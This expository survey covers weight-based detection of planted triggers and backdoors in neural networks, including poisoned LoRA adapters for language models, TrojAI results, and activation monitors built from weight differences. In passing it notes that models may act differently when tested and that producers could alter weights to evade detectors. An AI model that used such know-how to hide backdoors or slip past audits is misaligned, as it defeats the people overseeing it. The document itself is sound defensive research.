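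Weight-based detectors have been tested most often on planted triggers, since a researcher can plant a trigger in some models and leave it out of others. None of the studies used models with a known harmful disposition. A trigger is an imperfect substitute for one because it is a narrow response that a little extra training can install, whereas a disposition could develop over the whole of training and leave no separate trace.

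### Planted triggers in a single checkpoint

An early test examined only the last layer of an image classifier. That layer has one row of weights per class, and a class's score is the dot product of its row with the network's features. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) studied networks with a trojan, a planted trigger that makes the network assign images to a target class, and found that the target class's weights often differ visibly from those of the other classes.

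Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The target class has to score high for any image that contains the trigger, whatever its other features, while the other classes have to score high only for their own images. In most common classifiers the features are never negative, so the target class's row of weights ends up with unusually many positive values. The test adds up each row and divides the gap between the two largest sums by the range of all the sums. If nine sums range from 1 to 2 and the tenth is 5, the ratio is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. For ten values drawn from a single normal distribution, the ratio exceeds 0.57 at most about once in a hundred times, so the tenth class would stand out.

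This test works on a single checkpoint because the other classes serve as the baseline. It isn't a spectral test, though, because rotating the layer's output directions would change the row sums but none of the singular values.

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Teams trained detectors on labelled sets of clean and trojaned models, then submitted them for testing on models the teams had not seen. The main metric became the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

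A team that included Michael Mahoney trained a classifier on simple statistics of the weights, such as extreme values, norms, stable rank and singular values.

| Task of the tested models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
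| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes, and a detector that gave every model a 50% chance of being trojaned would score 0.69. In the last round, the classifier ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities scored worse than that detector's. An auditor with only one model has nothing to rank it against and must rely on the probability. The scores also combine all the statistics, so they do not show how much the singular values contributed.

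Another method in the programme used the weights directly instead of the statistics. It put all of a model's weights in one vector, subtracted those of a reference model and trained a linear classifier on the result. Its AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds, including one on object detection. In a second object-detection round its AUC was 0.52, while the best other detector reached 0.93.

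Comparing weights position by position makes sense only if each position means the same thing in every model. That is roughly true of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, but not of networks trained from different random weights, because their hidden units can come in any order. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) therefore recommends sorting each matrix's entries by size when networks start from random weights. Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of fine-tuned image classifiers.

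Sorting the weights discards their arrangement, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the spectrum of a trained matrix and that of a shuffled one. The detector for digit classifiers must therefore have relied on the sizes of individual weights, not on learned spectral structure.

Detection became harder as models grew, although larger models also have more features for a detector to overfit. Detectors worked well across different architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and number of training epochs. Some false alarms came from clean models that had learned shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, because these shortcuts can act like triggers.

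The results for language models also depended on how reliable the trigger was. Four teams' detectors, which may not have used weights alone, had a perfect AUC on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On twelve models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Some planted behaviour cannot feasibly be detected, as Goldwasser, Kim and two colleagues proved in 2022.

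### Adapters and the limits of calibration

Many developers share fine-tuned language models as adapters. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves each original matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. The adapter file contains only this low-rank update, so an auditor gets the difference from the base model without computing it.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that never runs the model. It examines the updates to the four attention matrices of one late layer. For each update, it computes the largest singular value, its share of the sum of all singular values, the entropy of the normalized singular values, the norm, and the kurtosis of the entries. The entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank computed from singular values.

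They trained a separate detector for each of three families of small language models, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family. The detectors made no errors on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters from each family. Poisoned adapters had more concentrated spectra and lower entropy, but no single statistic was enough. The largest singular value's share had an average AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the family, and the two measures of size had only 0.57 to 0.65. The best statistic in the Llama family, at 0.98, was kurtosis, which describes the matrix's entries and not its spectrum.

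A perfect score on 50 clean adapters doesn't rule out false alarms on others. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.8%, all 50 would still pass one time in twenty. The test adapters also closely resembled the calibration adapters. The poisoned ones used the same two kinds of trigger, and the clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) used a more closely matched comparison. All the adapters taught a model to recognize prompts that try to hijack it, and the poisoned ones differed only in some added training examples that made a certain phrase disable the check. The best weight statistic measured how unevenly an adapter changed the model. It was the standard deviation, across 196 matrices, of the size of the update to each matrix, corrected for the matrix's dimensions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen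 model, this statistic separated all 30 poisoned adapters from all four clean ones.

Chance can't plausibly explain that result, since a statistic unrelated to poisoning would place four particular adapters at the bottom of 34 only about once in 46,000 times. But four clean adapters are too few to set a threshold. If the threshold is the highest value among those four, a fifth clean adapter has a one-in-five chance of exceeding it, even though the measured false-alarm rate is zero.

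Lelle's measures of how strongly the largest singular values dominate scored close to chance, between 0.52 and 0.64, which seems to contradict the results of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. In Lelle's data, though, the entropy of the updates to the MLP matrices was lower in poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.92, so the two studies agree on the direction of that effect. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices of one layer in their main experiments, while Lelle's adapters changed the attention and MLP matrices of every layer. An update confined to a few matrices might be more concentrated, which could explain the remaining difference, but nobody has tested this.

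The weight statistic that worked for the small Qwen model failed on the other base models.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC of the norm statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 4 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4 | 19 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 0.56 |

In the small Qwen model, poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. In the larger one, the shift was only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the random seed had a larger effect than the poison. A weaker attack doesn't explain the difference, because the trigger worked at least as well in the larger model. For Llama, four other statistics separated the clean and poisoned adapters perfectly. But with only three adapters of each kind, a useless statistic has a one in ten chance of doing this, and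 Lelle's set contained 19 statistics.

Even within the small model, the threshold depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can easily fix this by reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrating a separate threshold for each rank.

A behavioural test transferred much better. It puts many phrases in front of the prompts and checks whether any of them changes the adapter's answers unusually often. With the threshold from the small Qwen model, the test correctly classified all seven larger Qwen adapters and all four Llama adapters it was applied to. But the phrases have to resemble the trigger. When they did not, the test missed six poisoned adapters in the small model, and the weight statistic caught all six.

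The weights were also misleading about where the trigger worked. Poisoning enlarged the updates to the MLP's gate matrices most, and of the three MLP matrices, it enlarged the down-projection's updates least. To find out which matrices mattered, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on prompts with the trigger and replaced some of its activations with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the down-projection in four layers reduced the trigger's success from 73% to 3%, while the best result for the gate was 10%.

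### What a trusted base model adds

For a model without a separate adapter file, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the base model to calculate how fine-tuning changed the weights. Suppose fine-tuning adds one direction of strength 0.5 to a large square noise matrix with a visibility threshold of 1. The spectrum of the result doesn't reveal the new direction. But subtracting the original matrix leaves only one nonzero singular value, 0.5, whose singular vectors are exactly the direction that fine-tuning added.

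Subtraction matters even more when fine-tuning mainly rotates singular vectors, as Borodin and colleagues found for continued training on specialized text. They compared each attention head's singular vectors before and after. In models pretrained on four trillion tokens, some heads changed considerably whatever the new material was, while others changed mainly for mathematics or mainly for general text. In a model pretrained on only 20 billion tokens, the changes were more evenly spread. Such patterns might help an auditor identify a model's fine-tuning data, but Borodin's group did not test this and used them to decide which heads to restore.

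Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned the difference into a monitor:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for two matrices in every layer, the attention-output matrix and the MLP's down-projection.
2. For each difference, keep the output directions of the 20 largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
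4. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

They tested the monitor on nine types of model with planted triggers, covering low-rank fine-tuning, full fine-tuning and training on poisoned human feedback. For eight types, it flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to prompts with the trigger. For the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were also common in the ordinary conversations, which had widened the normal ranges. False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed below 1%.

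The researchers also derived an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If n inputs arrive in random order, the last has a 1-in-n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 conversations. In practice the rate falls faster, since one unusual input often sets new highs or lows along several directions at once.

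This monitor flags individual inputs. If nobody uses the trigger, it flags nothing, so an absence of flags does not show that a model is clean. The directions come from the weights, but detecting anything along them requires running the model.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a more open-ended audit, which comes closer to finding out what a model was fine-tuned on. They ran a million conversations through each of three public models and had a language model describe the conversations with the most extreme similarity to each direction. Emojis came up in 26 descriptions for Qwen 2.5 and in one or two for each of the other models. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emojis in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

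The descriptions could also be checked against OLMo's fine-tuning data, which is public. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data and appeared in three of the descriptions. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the data but appeared in none. The descriptions can therefore reveal some of what a model trained on, but a topic missing from them may still have been in the data. The method also can't find behaviour that none of the conversations brings out.

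To see how much the base model contributed, the researchers repeated the test using singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights themselves. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An auditor with only one checkpoint could not know which result to expect.

### How often an alarm would be right

A detector's error rates do not tell an auditor how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose that 1% of models contain a trigger, and that a detector catches 90% of these and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a trigger and 9,900 do not:

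| | With a trigger | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms (15%) are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%. A negative result is more informative because it lowers the chance of a trigger from 1% to about 0.1%.

The same calculation applies to detectors with perfect test scores. The test by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues couldn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. At that rate, if their detector caught every poisoned adapter, 15% of its alarms would again be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms.

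Checking each alarm with a second test helps a great deal. If a behavioural test had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real cases and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. The gain would be smaller if both tests misclassified the same models, for example clean models with natural shortcuts.

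False alarms also accumulate within a single model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, each with a query-key and a value-output product, which makes 2,048 products in total. Testing every product at the 1% level would flag about 20 of them even if nothing were wrong. Testing ten unrelated statistics on each would produce about 205 flags. To keep the chance of any false flag at 1% for one statistic, an auditor would have to test each product at a level of about one in 205,000. Estimating the cutoff for that level directly would take hundreds of thousands of simulated products.

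To show that a head is abnormal, an auditor has to compare it with heads from healthy models of the same design. Most trained matrices differ from random ones, so a tiny p-value against a random matrix shows only that the head has learned something. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this.

### Innocent changes that look like evidence

Such a comparison can still mislead if the healthy models had different training settings. In October 2026 Andriianov and colleagues published results for their spectral weight decay, which subtracts roughly the same amount from every singular value. In language models with 257 million parameters, a strong setting of this method reduced the mean effective rank, computed from singular values, by a factor of 2.17 compared with no weight decay, while the loss on new text rose by only 1.10%.

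For comparison, as transformers learned modular addition, the effective rank of the MLP's input matrix fell by a factor of about 2.5 from its value at step 4,000. A developer who wants a model that compresses well could lower effective rank nearly as much as a network does when it replaces memorized answers with a rule. An auditor unaware of the new weight decay might conclude that the language model had learned unusually compact rules.

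The change was also uneven across the network, since spectral weight decay had little effect on the rank of the token embeddings and the output matrix. An auditor who compared these with the attention and MLP matrices would find a striking contrast caused by the training method, not by any learned mechanism.

Timing mattered too. When Andriianov's group applied the method only in a short fine-tuning stage, they needed much stronger settings to change the rank, and the loss was substantially higher at the same rank. So, at least with this method, a very low rank in a model that still performs well is more likely to come from pretraining than from a brief later stage. That is evidence about the model's history, but it doesn't show whether anything harmful happened.

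Choices as minor as the random seed can have effects as large as those an auditor is looking for. Among Lelle's four clean adapters for the larger Qwen model, the highest value of the norm statistic was 9% above the lowest. In the small model, where the detector worked perfectly, the statistic averaged less than 5% higher in poisoned adapters than in clean ones.

### Where static weight analysis can help

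Static weight analysis is still worth doing because it is fast and doesn't depend on guessing the right inputs. Lelle computed the norm statistic for an adapter in less than a second on one processor core. At that speed, one core could screen 100,000 adapters within about 28 hours. The analysis needs no training data, and auditors can use it to check a file before anyone runs it.

Some language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave differently when tested. An audit of weights alone also avoids this problem, because measuring a stored matrix does not change it. However, the model's producers can still change its weights to avoid detection, and Puertolas Merenciano's group explicitly assumed an attacker who does not know about the detector.

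The failures above suggest how an auditor could use weights as part of a larger investigation:

1. Decide what to look for, and choose the statistics and thresholds before examining the model.
2. Obtain a trusted base model if there is one, and analyze the difference from it.
3. Collect healthy models with the same architecture, size and training method, with several random seeds. For adapters, match the rank as well.
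4. Calibrate on models known to have the problem and on enough healthy ones to measure a low false-alarm rate. Then test the detector on kinds of trigger that were not in the calibration set.
5. Treat an alarm as a reason to run the model, not as a verdict.

The third step is the hardest for large models, since few organizations can afford to train several comparable copies. An auditor can sometimes make substitutes for those copies. In TrojAI, one of the most successful methods for cases with little data trained several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model, then compared their weights with the original's. Poisoned models differed from their students in measurable ways. But training the students requires running the suspect model, so the method is not a static test.

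For the last step, Reese and colleagues describe a method called trigger inversion, which searches for an input that switches on the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power than analyzing weights, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially for larger models. It can also produce the trigger itself, which is much better evidence than a high score from a classifier. The report suggests screening models quickly with weight analysis, then checking the flagged ones with trigger inversion.

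An auditor can also follow up by reading the model's activations, using the weights to help choose what to measure. Zhong and Raghunathan tested probes, which are directions in activation space, on a model with a planted trigger. They built the probes from pairs of contrasting sentences, following 2024 work at Anthropic. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but could not perfectly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. One direction from the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights cleanly separated the prompts with the trigger from those without it.
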